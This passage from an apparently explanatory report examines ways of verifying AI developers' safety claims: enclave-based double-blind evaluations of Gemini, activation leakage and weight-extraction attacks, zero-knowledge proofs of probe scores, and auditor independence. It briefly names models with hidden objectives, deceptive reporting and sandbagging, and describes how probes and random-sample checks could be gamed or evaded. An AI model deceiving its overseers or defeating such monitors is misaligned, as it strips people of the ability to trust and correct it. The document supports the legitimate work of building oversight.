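The other two thresholds have similar problems. Seth and Sankarapu measure the ablation's effect against the "refusal-rate distribution", but do not say whether this is the variation between prompts or between repeated runs. If the refusal rate varies by 2 points from run to run, a drop of 3 points would be enough to meet the threshold. If safety training had no real effect on the probe's direction, random noise would still make the measured change positive about half the time. All three thresholds need a comparison with random directions or components, like the one in the dictionary audit.

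A more basic difficulty is that the pilot does not cover the claims that motivate it. The verifier must be able to use test cases to decide whether the model does what the developer says. Nobody can do this for the absence of a hidden objective, though it is possible for refusals. The developer of the purchasing agent could submit the claim that its model reports overspending honestly in a given set of scenarios, but not the claim that the model has no inclination to deceive people.

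Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and smaller patching experiments can already run in enclaves on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They call full patching on models with 405 billion or more "aspirational", because enclaves cannot yet run models that large without prohibitive overhead. Anthropic did not report Sonnet's size, so outsiders cannot tell which group it belongs to. Comparing the model before and after safety training also requires the earlier version, which developers may refuse to share for competitive reasons. One chip-day would be enough to retrain one or two small dictionaries, but not to run a seed test at Sonnet's scale.

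They think the strongest objection is that the pilot might only replace weak behavioural evidence with weak internal evidence that looks more scientific. A probe can give reproducible results without detecting anything the model relies on for safety. A developer could even train a model to have a tidy internal pattern that passes the test but doesn't affect its behaviour in real use. They answer that three independent kinds of evidence are harder to fake than one. That is probably true, but the three are less independent than they appear, because the verifier follows the developer's code for all of them.

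They would substantially revise their position if, over two or three years, such pilots did no better than well-designed behavioural tests at telling aligned models from subtly misaligned ones. Testing this would require a blind auditing game, since nobody knows which commercial models are misaligned.

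## The Gemini enclave pilot and review without handing over the model

Most of the checks on a feature dictionary need the model's activations, but a developer that fears theft won't send its model to an outside reviewer. A secure enclave is hardware that encrypts data in use and signs a record of the software it runs, so the reviewer can test the model without receiving a copy. The developer loads the model, the reviewer loads the test, and each side gets back only what both have agreed to release. In 2026, Google and four partners used an enclave for what they believe was the first test of a proprietary, near-frontier model on another organisation's secret prompts.

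### How a secure enclave works

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on the Google pilot, describes two risks of renting a computer. The owner could read the data on it, or could run a different program from the one requested and send back false results.

Encryption reduces the risk of spying. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key that encrypts everything in the enclave's memory and disappears when the enclave shuts down, so a technician who removed the memory would find only scrambled data. The chip also derives a separate, private signing key from secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into it. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

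But encryption doesn't protect the data if the software inside the enclave copies it out. Starting with the firmware, each layer of software therefore computes a fingerprint of the next layer before starting it, up to the application. The chip signs the full list of fingerprints, and this signed list is the attestation. The user sends a new random number with the request and checks for it in the reply, so nobody can reuse an old attestation. The attestation also contains a public key that the enclave created at start-up, so the user can encrypt data that only that enclave can decrypt.

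A fingerprint shows that the software hasn't changed, but not what it does. Outsiders can check what it does if the source code is public and the build is reproducible, meaning that everyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same file. They can then read the code, compile it and compare the fingerprints. One honest person who gets a different result can expose a substitution.

Nobody outside the chip maker can check the lowest layers this way, because Intel and AMD keep that code secret. Users have to trust the chip maker or use cryptographic proofs that need no trusted hardware. Trask, Messing and colleagues consider the remaining risk small, since every customer gets the same low-level code and a cloud company can't alter it to target one of them. They think the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break the guarantees. The guarantees would also fail if the chips'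 secret numbers leaked.

Enclaves have had flaws that could be exploited without collusion. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) lists several kinds of past attack, including deliberately induced hardware faults and side channels, which reveal secrets through clues such as timing. Programming mistakes can also make enclaves insecure. Before Meta launched a WhatsApp feature that processes private messages in enclaves, the security company Trail of Bits found several flaws that compromised users' privacy, all of which Meta has since fixed. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) warns that any input missing from the fingerprints can become a weakness.

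### The test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

Google announced the pilot in August 2026 and described its methods in the technical paper. Its partners were the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the benchmark organisation MLCommons, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit whose PySyft software coordinated the test. The aim was to keep test questions secret from the developer. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a model trained on its test questions to a student who has seen the exam paper.

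The procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers the prompts and the evaluation code.
2. One of them starts an enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Both request an attestation and check it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side can upload a fake model or test for the other to practise on.
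5. Both upload the real material and can black out secret parts of their code.
6. Each side reads what it can of the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the approved code and sends the results to whichever party they have chosen, or to both.

The pilot used a single H100, an AI chip made by NVIDIA, in Google's cloud. AVERI ran prompts from a reserve that MLCommons had never shown to any model, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI staff decrypted and judged the responses. Singapore's institute ran its own prompts, which were meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

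According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or responses. The technical paper reports no scores, so it is evidence that such a test is possible, but not that Gemini did well.

The paper puts the computing overhead below 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not from the pilot. The overhead may be higher on newer chips. A study on the website of Phala, a vendor of confidential computing, found that encryption slowed text generation on NVIDIA's B300 by 13–22% for ordinary language models, and by up to 25% for models that use only some of their parts for each token. The chip itself runs at nearly full speed, but encrypted traffic to and from it causes a delay that matters more as the chip gets faster. Trask, Messing and colleagues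 regard legal agreements and code review as a bigger obstacle than computing time.

#### Where the evaluators had to trust Google

The pilot did not fully implement the design. Code that one party hides could in principle copy the other party's data out of the enclave. The design therefore restricts hidden code to an approved list of functions, none of which can send data out. Gemini's code relied on proprietary functions, and replacing them was too much work for the project, so AVERI could neither inspect all the code nor confirm that the hidden parts called only approved functions. Google told AVERI about this limitation, and AVERI accepted it.

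The attestation also had problems. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders cannot reproduce the finished version because private signing keys go into it. The attestation depended on Google's services to sign and verify it.

Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave. An evaluator who suspected Google of reading its prompts would have had less protection than the paper's "cryptographic guarantees" suggest. That level of protection may be acceptable when the main worry is an accidental leak of test questions, but a reviewer who wants to catch a developer misreporting its results should insist on another company's cloud and an independent check of the attestation.

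None of the procedure's seven steps shows that the model in the enclave is the one customers use, either. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a partial solution, in which the enclave's signed results go into a public registry where users can check whether they are dealing with the audited system. For this to work, the public service must also prove which model it runs. This is plausible, since Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for running such a service with enclaves.

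### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

Two years earlier, the UK's AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined had tried a similar procedure without any real secrets.

| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, a public model standing in for Anthropic's own | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with private weights |
| Test material | Five rows of a public biology dataset | Private prompts from MLCommons and Singapore's institute |
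| Enclave | H100 in Microsoft's cloud | H100 in Google's cloud |
| Attestation checked by | Microsoft and NVIDIA services | Google services |
| Visibility of code | Evaluation code and model architecture visible | Some of Google's code hidden |
| Results reported | Time taken | No scores |

Agreeing on the evaluation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the material into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. A real review would involve far more code and more cautious lawyers, so the human work would probably still take up most of the time.

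The trial was more independent than the Gemini pilot in one respect, because the company that supplied the model did not run the cloud. But it did not show whether Anthropic would trust the method with Claude. The evaluator could see GPT-2's whole architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues also warn that large models need many chips and that the timing of the traffic between them could reveal secrets, a risk that neither the trial nor the pilot tested.

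*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) concludes that developers can no longer use privacy, security or intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing access. GPT-2 and five rows of data are weak evidence for that conclusion. OpenMined also lists Beers and Toner's research centre among its early supporters. They are more persuasive on their other main point, that in all of OpenMined's projects up to then, the owner of the system could reject any research question. An enclave can protect a developer during a review, but the developer still has to agree to the review.

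### What a review of activations would add

Both projects tested behaviour. AVERI could judge whether Gemini's responses were harmful but could not have checked a claim about a "deception" feature. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need access to internals to deal with unspoken evaluation awareness. Apollo cites the steering experiments on Mythos Preview as an example of what outsiders should be able to do.

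An enclave could let an outside reviewer test the model without receiving a copy of it. In the purchasing example, the reviewer could submit a secret set of lies and honest statements, read the feature's value on each, and steer the model to see whether its behaviour changes. The attestation would show that the agreed code had produced the numbers, which would largely settle whether the computation was run as claimed. The reviewer's tests would still have to be good enough to show whether the feature's label is accurate.

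*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a design presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adds two components to an ordinary enclave. An "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" lets the reviewer request signals from inside the model without seeing its weights, and a controlled exit limits what can leave the enclave. The paper considers the enclave technology ready for use, but someone still has to build and test the interface.

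Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tried a similar approach, with a design that lets reviewers record activations, steer the model and compute gradients, all within limits. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters, on eight chips in an enclave. It recorded activations with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AISI. Encryption made this about 33% slower. The account comes from Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave service, but its timings from another set of runs help explain the slowdown.

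| How the model ran | Time without encryption | Time with encryption | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| Step by step, without the tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| Step by step, with the tool | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

Normally, the software records the sequence of operations for generating a token and replays it on the chip with a single instruction. The tool cannot copy activations during a replay, so the model has to run step by step. Each step requires communication between the processor and the AI chip, and the enclave slows that communication.

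The table also shows a larger slowdown that has nothing to do with encryption. Even without an enclave, the model took about 3.5 times as long with the tool as it did normally (1.567 / 0.445). McCann-Sayles and Verma think some of the additional slowdown from encryption could disappear if only the layers under study ran step by step. This change should also reduce the larger slowdown.

Seth and Sankarapu may have been too pessimistic about analysing the largest models in enclaves, since Pour Demain found a tolerable slowdown on a model well above their mark of 405 billion parameters. But Pour Demain timed the recording of activations, and full patching needs many more runs.

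### How measurements can leak a model

Suppose the reviewer studies 10,000 tokens from the purchasing agent, and each activation consists of 8,192 numbers stored at two bytes each. Exporting the activations from one layer would release

8,192 × 10,000 × 2 = 163,840,000 bytes,

or about 164 megabytes. If the reviewer runs a probe inside the enclave and exports only one two-byte score per token, the total is 20,000 bytes, or 20 kilobytes. That is 8,192 times less, and it may be all the reviewer needs to compare lies with honest statements.

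Developers have good reason to care about the difference. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues demonstrated an attack that recovered part of a commercial language model from its outputs, without access to its weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, cites this attack.

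The attack exploits the last step of a language model, which multiplies the final activation h by a fixed matrix W to give a score to every possible next token. With 100,000 possible tokens, each output is a list of 100,000 scores. If h has 8,192 numbers, at most 8,192 of these lists can be independent, and every further list is a weighted sum of those. An attacker who collects enough lists can count the independent ones to find the model's width, which is the length of h. The attacker can also recover W from the same lists, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

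Raw activations would let an attacker do something similar deeper inside the model. Suppose a reviewer exports the activations before and after the model multiplies them by a matrix A. If 8,192 of the "before" activations are linearly independent, an attacker could calculate A from them and their "after" counterparts, up to rounding error. The 10,000 tokens in the example could be enough. A whole layer also includes steps other than matrix multiplication, so copying one would take more data and probably give only an approximation. Even activations from a single layer reveal the model's width and could help a competitor train an imitation.

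Small outputs can also be unsafe. A dishonest reviewer could set one of a probe's weights to 1 and the rest to 0, so that the score is one of the raw numbers in the activation. After 8,192 such runs on the same text, one for each weight, the reviewer would have the full 164 megabytes. The controlled exit therefore has to limit the total released over the whole review, and someone has to check which probes the reviewer uses.

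A limit on export size works best against theft of the entire model. At two bytes per parameter, a model as large as GLM-5.1 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, so copying it out would require more than 9,000 exports of 164 megabytes. The limit is less effective against attacks like Carlini's, which need only a small part of the model.

Overly strict limits on what the enclave releases would weaken the review. In AISI's sandbagging game, a closer look at which words activated the probes would have helped the auditors, and a single average per conversation would hide that detail. A sensible compromise would be to train probes inside the enclave, export scores for every token in a limited number of conversations, and release only averages for the rest. Both sides should agree on these rules before the test. Otherwise the developer could cite security to block an awkward result.

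### The RUSI ratings and the alternatives to enclaves

The RUSI taskforce consulted 39 experts and rated the security risks of different kinds of access. Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative, and the project did not cover access by government regulators. Google supported the project. The table shows four kinds of access that an interpretability reviewer might want.

| Access | Risks rated high | Risks rated medium |
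|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Getting past safeguards | Theft by imitation, harmful use, stolen credentials, access that continues after the review |
| Reading internals | Theft of weights or architecture, accidental exposure | Reconstruction of the model's methods, getting past safeguards, harmful use, stolen credentials |
| Modifying internals | Manipulation of the model, getting past safeguards, harmful use, access that continues after the review | Theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials |
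| Training data | Reconstruction of the model's methods, accidental exposure | Manipulation of the model, harmful use, stolen credentials |

The categories are too broad for deciding what access an interpretability reviewer should get. "Reading internals" covers both activations and weights, although a thief could get the whole model from a copy of the weights but not from 20 kilobytes of probe scores. "Modifying internals" covers both steering and permanent changes to the weights. Steering inside an enclave ends with the run and can't affect customers, so it probably deserves a lower rating than retraining.

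The report recommends enclaves for access to weights, along with measures that need no special hardware. Developers can screen reviewers, log their sessions, limit access to the agreed task and make credentials expire automatically. Contracts can require reviewers to destroy data and report breaches. These measures help but can fail. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

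On-site work avoids sending out a copy of the model. Beers and Toner point out that arrangements requiring a secure facility are hard to scale and often come with long legal agreements and limits on what researchers may ask. But reviewers on site can talk to staff, and METR's repeat visits to OpenAI cleared up a misunderstanding that no attestation would have revealed. However, a reviewer who uses the developer's computers usually has no independent proof that the results are genuine. For an important interpretability claim, the best arrangement would be to work on site and run the decisive measurements in an enclave.

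### Whether enclaves would help reviewers without close ties

Trask, Messing and colleagues write that usually only evaluators with deep relationships with a developer, such as those working as its employees, get copies of its most advanced models' weights. They cite no evidence for this, and many of them work for Google or OpenMined, which both have an interest in promoting an alternative to handing over weights. They also write that many evaluators need and receive direct access to weights for work such as probing and steering, but they name none of these evaluators.

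The remark still fits what is publicly known about access in general. METR reviewed several of Anthropic's reports before it got employee-like access there, and OpenAI chose the organisations whose staff it hosts. However, METR's published lists of evidence do not mention activations, so close ties may be necessary but not sufficient for deep access.

Enclaves could weaken this link, because a developer would need less trust in a reviewer who can't take the model away. A university group that had never worked with Google could in theory receive the same measurements as a long-standing partner. The pilot did not test this. Staff from AVERI, MLCommons and Singapore's institute co-wrote the paper with Google employees, and its lead author is affiliated with Google and OpenMined. These ties don't invalidate the technical work, but Google has yet to show that it would accept a reviewer it did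 not know or one likely to be hostile.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an academic consensus that secure infrastructure can make deeper access possible, but also a gap between what is possible and what developers have done. In a useful next pilot, a reviewer with no ties to the developer would check a published interpretability claim in another company's cloud and publish the scores.

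## Zero-knowledge proofs of internal measurements

A reviewer who tests a model in an enclave still has to trust the chip maker. A zero-knowledge proof removes that need. The developer runs the calculation on its own computers and publishes a proof of the result that anyone can check without seeing the model's weights. Such proofs used to be far too slow for large models, but by November 2026 the fastest systems needed a few minutes on one chip.

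Nobody appears to have published a proof of a probe's score or a feature's value. But both are short calculations on activations, and existing systems prove how a model computes its activations. That is enough to work out what such a proof would require and how much computation it would take. One claim a developer might want to prove is that its deception probe fired on fewer than 1% of 1,000 agreed prompts.

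### Commitments

As in the dictionary audit, the developer starts by committing to its weights. It runs them through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of weights with the same fingerprint, so the developer can't switch to a better-behaved model after seeing the test.

A plain fingerprint can reveal the data it was computed from. If the data only record whether a probe fired, an outsider can compute the fingerprints of "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random number to the data before hashing.

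For a model with billions of weights, it helps to build the fingerprint as a Merkle tree. The developer hashes each block of weights, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash is left. To reveal one block later, the developer shows the block and one extra hash for each level of the tree, which is only 30 hashes for a billion blocks.

### How a proof can be quicker than the calculation

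*Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) defines a zero-knowledge proof by three properties. *Completeness* means that an honest developer can always prove a true statement. *Soundness* means that a dishonest developer can't prove a false statement, except with negligible probability. *Zero knowledge* means that the reviewer learns only that the statement is true.

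Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, which is much easier to check than to do. Suppose the developer multiplies a matrix X, with one row for each of 1,024 tokens, by a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix W, and reports the result Y. The reviewer picks a random list of 4,096 numbers, v, and checks whether

Y v = X (W v).

Computing Y takes about 17 billion multiplications, but this check takes only about 25 million. If even one entry of Y is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ.

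In this simple version the reviewer still sees W. Many systems for language models use a related method, the sumcheck protocol, in which the reviewer needs only a few values calculated from the committed matrices. Random masking can stop those values from revealing anything. The developer must not know v in advance, so both sides derive it by hashing the earlier parts of the proof. Hashing also removes the need to exchange messages and lets other people check the same proof years later.

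### The statement to be proved

| Public | Secret |
|---|---|
| The commitment C to the weights | The weights W and the random number r in the commitment |
| The model's architecture | The activations hᵢ |
| The probe's weights w, its cut-off τ, and the layer and token it reads | The score for each prompt |
| The prompts x₁ to x₁₀₀₀, with any standing instructions | Which prompts made the probe fire |

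The developer proves that it knows W and r such that

Commit(W, r) = C and b₁ + b₂ + … + b₁₀₀₀ ≤ 9.

Here hᵢ is the activation that a model with weights W computes on prompt xᵢ, and bᵢ is 1 if w · hᵢ > τ and 0 otherwise. The proof has to cover every step from the weights to the count:

1. The weights in the calculation are the ones in the commitment.
2. The model turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, which it looks up in W.
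3. The model applies its layers in order, up to the one the probe reads. The developer proves the matrix products with checks like the one above. Other steps, such as the softmax function that turns attention scores into proportions, are harder to express as multiplications. For these, the developer uses a public table of inputs and outputs and proves that every pair it used is in the table.
4. The score is w · hᵢ, which takes 4,096 multiplications if the activation has 4,096 numbers.
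5. The developer compares the score with the cut-off.
6. The developer adds up the results and shows that the total is at most nine.

The comparison in step 5 is complicated because proof systems use whole numbers that return to zero on reaching a large prime p. Suppose the score is 1.6 and the cut-off is 1.5, stored as 1,600 and 1,500. To hide that the probe fired, a developer must prove that the cut-off minus the score lies between zero and, say, a million. The difference is −100, which becomes p − 100 in this arithmetic. In Sable, one of the systems below, p is about 2.1 billion, so p − 100 is far above a million and the attempt fails.

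The layers after the probe don't affect its score, so proving the score of a probe halfway through the model takes only about half the work of proving the whole model's computation. *NanoZK* (2026) describes the closest published design, which proves a model's computation layer by layer and keeps the activations between layers hidden. A developer could stop the proof at the probe's layer and add steps 4 to 6.

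### From small audits to large language models

Two projects from 2024 established the general form of such a proof. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZKAudit, in which the developer publishes hashes of its training data and weights, proves that it trained those weights on those data, and then proves the answer to an audit question F(data, weights). The probe count is one possible F. ZKAudit reveals the architecture and does not protect against tampered training data.

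The other project, *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024), is even closer to the probe claim. It proved that models with fixed private weights reached a stated accuracy or fairness score on public inputs. A developer would only have to replace the score with the probe count.

The main obstacle was speed. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving the smallest GPT-2 model on 16 tokens still took about 104 seconds, using ordinary processors and 16-bit numbers. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues designed a faster method for such models, which proves GPT-2 in about 22 seconds.

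zkLLM, a 2024 system by Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang, extended proofs to models with up to 13 billion parameters. The largest took 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives a full set of measurements for zkLLM on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Speeds can be hard to reproduce, however. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that zkLLM's public code, on a slightly different chip, needed 47.8 seconds per layer, or about 25.5 minutes for 32 layers.

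In November 2026, a team from Anthropic and several partners released FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that it is meant to let a provider commit to a model and prove that each reply came from that model. The team tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses about 16 billion for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and that the commitment then covers about 16 million requests.

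*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that is about as fast per parameter as FlashProve but doesn't hide the weights. Each proof reveals some values calculated from the model's internal numbers, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to recover the weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights |
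|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 s for one run | 183 kB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 223 s for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB per text | 17 s per text | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s | No |

FlashProve's speed would make it practical to prove the probe claim. If each of the 1,000 prompts had 1,024 tokens, proving them all at 110 tokens per second would take about 2.6 hours on one H100 chip. The proofs would total about 19 gigabytes, and checking them one after another would take about 4.7 hours on 24 processor threads. The one previous system to prove Llama 4 Maverick's output needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. At that rate, the 1,000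 prompts would take about 20 months.

These figures assume that a probe proof takes about as much computation as FlashProve's current proof. Someone would also have to write the additional code. The proofs for individual prompts must hide each result and reveal only the total, or readers would learn which prompts made the probe fire.

### The extra cost of a feature dictionary

Suppose the developer uses a sparse autoencoder instead of a probe. With 65,536 features and activations of 4,096 numbers, calculating every feature's value takes

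4,096 × 65,536 = 268,435,456

multiplications per token. An 8-billion-parameter model does roughly one multiplication per parameter, or 8 billion per token, so the dictionary adds only about 3%.

Besides multiplications, a proof must compare each feature's value with zero, which takes one or more table lookups. Sable makes about 26 million lookups per token for its 32-billion-parameter model. Even if each feature needed ten lookups, the dictionary would add only about 2.5% to that number.

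Proving a claim about a single feature takes even less computation. In the basic design, a feature's value does not depend on the other features, so the developer needs 4,096 multiplications to prove that one "deception" feature was inactive, the same as for the probe. Covering 500 related features would take about 2 million.

In the TopK design, which *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) applies to every dictionary it evaluates, only the features with the k largest values count as active. Proving that a feature was inactive still takes little computation, because the developer only has to show that k other features had larger values. Proving that a feature was active is harder, because the developer has to compare its value with those of all the other features.

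The model accounts for most of the computation unless the dictionary is very large. A dictionary with 33.5 million features, like the largest for Claude 3 Sonnet, would take about 137 billion multiplications per token at the same width, 17 times as many as the 8-billion-parameter model. With a dictionary that large, the developer should prove the computation of only the features that the claim names.

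### What a valid proof leaves open

#### The deployed model

The proof applies to the committed weights, but the developer could be serving customers a different model. FlashProve could help if the developer used it to prove that replies to customers came from the same committed weights. Proving every reply would take 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model. Proving one reply in a thousand, chosen at random, would add less than 10%. If the developer had published fingerprints of all its replies before the random choice, and all 299 chosen replies passed, a reviewer could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the replies came from another model.

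FlashProve is not quite ready for this. Chatbots usually pick each token with some randomness, and Solberg points out that FlashProve does not check that choice. By default, each proof covers only the most likely next token after a text.

Proofs also don't cover computation that the developer doesn't declare. Lui (2026) notes in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* that such checks need other measures to account for undeclared computation. A company could prove everything about its public model while its staff used a more dangerous one on other computers.

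#### The prompts

A zero-knowledge proof of this kind can't keep the test prompts secret from the developer the way an enclave can, because the developer's computers need the prompts in readable form to produce the proof. A developer who knew the prompts early enough could train the model on them until they no longer triggered the probe.

The developer should therefore commit to the model, the probe and the cut-off before the reviewer reveals the prompts, and the reviewer should use each set of prompts only once. With a system like ZKAudit, the developer could also prove that none of the prompts appear in its committed training data, though this check would miss reworded copies. The developer would also have to prove that it trained the model only on that data, which would take far more computation than proving the probe claim.

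#### The meaning of the probe

A probe whose weights are all zero scores zero on every prompt, so with any positive cut-off it never fires. The developer could give a valid proof of the 1% claim for this useless probe.

The developer could rule out such extreme cases with a second proof, under the same commitments, that the probe fires on at least 95% of an agreed set of lies. But a probe can pass this test by reacting to words that happen to be common in those lies. Finding out what it detects takes the same kinds of tests as checking a feature's label, such as near misses and steering.

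#### Rounding

Language models normally use floating-point numbers, which the computer rounds after each step, so results can change slightly with the software or the number of requests processed together. Proofs need exact arithmetic, so FlashProve and Sable prove the computations of a whole-number version of the model.

That version's most likely next token often differs from the original model's. For Sable, the two differed at 13.7% of positions in a standard text collection. Solberg reports 6.8% and 9.4% for FlashProve on two sets of text. General ability changed much less. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 answered 81.8% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 83.2% for the original.

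No comparable figures seem to exist for probe scores, but rounding could reverse the result. For example, the whole-number version might change each score by up to 0.1. If the probe fires on six prompts in the proof and eight others score less than 0.1 below the cut-off, it might fire on as many as 14 in the real model, and the claim would be false.

The developer can allow for this by lowering the cut-off in the statement by 0.1. If at most nine prompts exceed the lower cut-off, then at most nine exceed the original cut-off in the real model. The weak point is the 0.1 figure, which someone has to establish by comparing the two versions on many texts.

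The other solution is to serve customers the whole-number model. Solberg built software that does this, and with 32 requests at once it generated text at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit version. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead proposes leaving the real model unchanged and checking parts of its floating-point calculations, allowing a small error at each step.

### Cheaper checks

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, where the reviewer trusts only cryptography and others may want to recheck the evidence. It recommends sampling for services that handle many requests, and enclaves for people who trust the hardware. A published safety claim fits the first case, but the methods that need less computation are also useful.

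#### Recomputing a random sample

Someone with the weights can check the developer's count by rerunning some of the prompts. If the probe fired on 30 of the 1,000 prompts but the developer reported nine, rerunning 140 random prompts would uncover at least one of the 21 falsified results about 96% of the time. Few outsiders have the weights of a closed model, so this check would usually have to be done in an enclave or at the company.

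#### Fingerprinting activations

*TOPLOC* describes a fingerprint of a model's activations that takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The fingerprint of a 1,024-token text takes up about 8 kilobytes, compared with almost 19 megabytes for a FlashProve proof. In tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision with no false alarms.

Checking a fingerprint requires the model, so the method doesn't directly help the general public. Its best use in a review may be to preserve evidence. A developer could publish fingerprints of the activations along with its claim, and a reviewer who gained access a year later could check whether the developer had run that model on those texts. The comparison is approximate, so a small change that affected only the probe might go undetected.

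#### Opening parts of a committed calculation

The developer can also commit to all the activations from a run and then reveal a few that the reviewer picks at random, with the weights that connect them. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports that this commitment took 5.8 milliseconds on Llama 2, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. A reviewer could check the 3.4-megabyte result in about 12 milliseconds. But each check reveals weights and activations, which a developer of a closed model will want to avoid.

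In Song's system, the provider commits to the complete record of a run and proves that randomly chosen blocks of the calculation are correct, without revealing what was sampled. This works well against a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model, because nearly every block would then be wrong. But at the default settings, the guarantee applies only when the wrong blocks account for at least half of the computing work. Lowering that threshold to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times as much computation.

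Random sampling is poorly suited to the probe claim because altering a small part of the computation is enough to suppress a probe's signal. A dishonest developer could subtract the probe's direction from the activations at one point in the record. Song's method checks each block against its own recorded input, so the later blocks would still pass. If the change made 1% of the computation wrong, 105 random samples would miss it about 35% of the time. A developer who could retry in private would need only about three attempts on average to pass. For a claim about a probe, a full proof is worth the extra computation.

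### What proofs can take over from an auditor

A proof can fully replace one task, rerunning the developer's analysis to see whether it produces the reported number. In some ways it can do this better than a human auditor, since it covers all 1,000 prompts and doesn't depend on the auditor's honesty. People to whom the developer would never give access can also check it. For example, the House of Commons committee that could not see the evidence behind METR's report could check a proof on an ordinary computer.

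Proofs also create some new work. Someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the system card, including the layer, the cut-off and the standing instructions, and examine the checking software, because a mistake there could let a false proof pass. Anthropic's team wrote a second, slower checker in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and the two checkers agreed on every test proof. But according to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that its paper, its Lean protocol and its running code match, so a person has to compare them by hand.

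People still have to choose prompts that resemble real use, find out what the probe detects, estimate how often it misses a lie, and judge whether the result supports the conclusion about safety. The auditors in AISI's sandbagging game misinterpreted their probe scores, so a proof that the scores were computed correctly would not have helped.

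## Who chooses and pays the auditor

The people who interpret a developer's measurements often depend on that developer for money, access or their next job. An experiment with pollution auditors in India provides unusually good evidence of how such dependence distorts audits and how to reduce the distortion.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement for two years, which they describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

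The existing system was strict on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees, the regulator recertified them every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. A firm that filed false reports could lose its licence. But plants could shop around for a favourable report. They paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping many of the measurements.

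The trial covered 473 plants. A random half of them got a new arrangement with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
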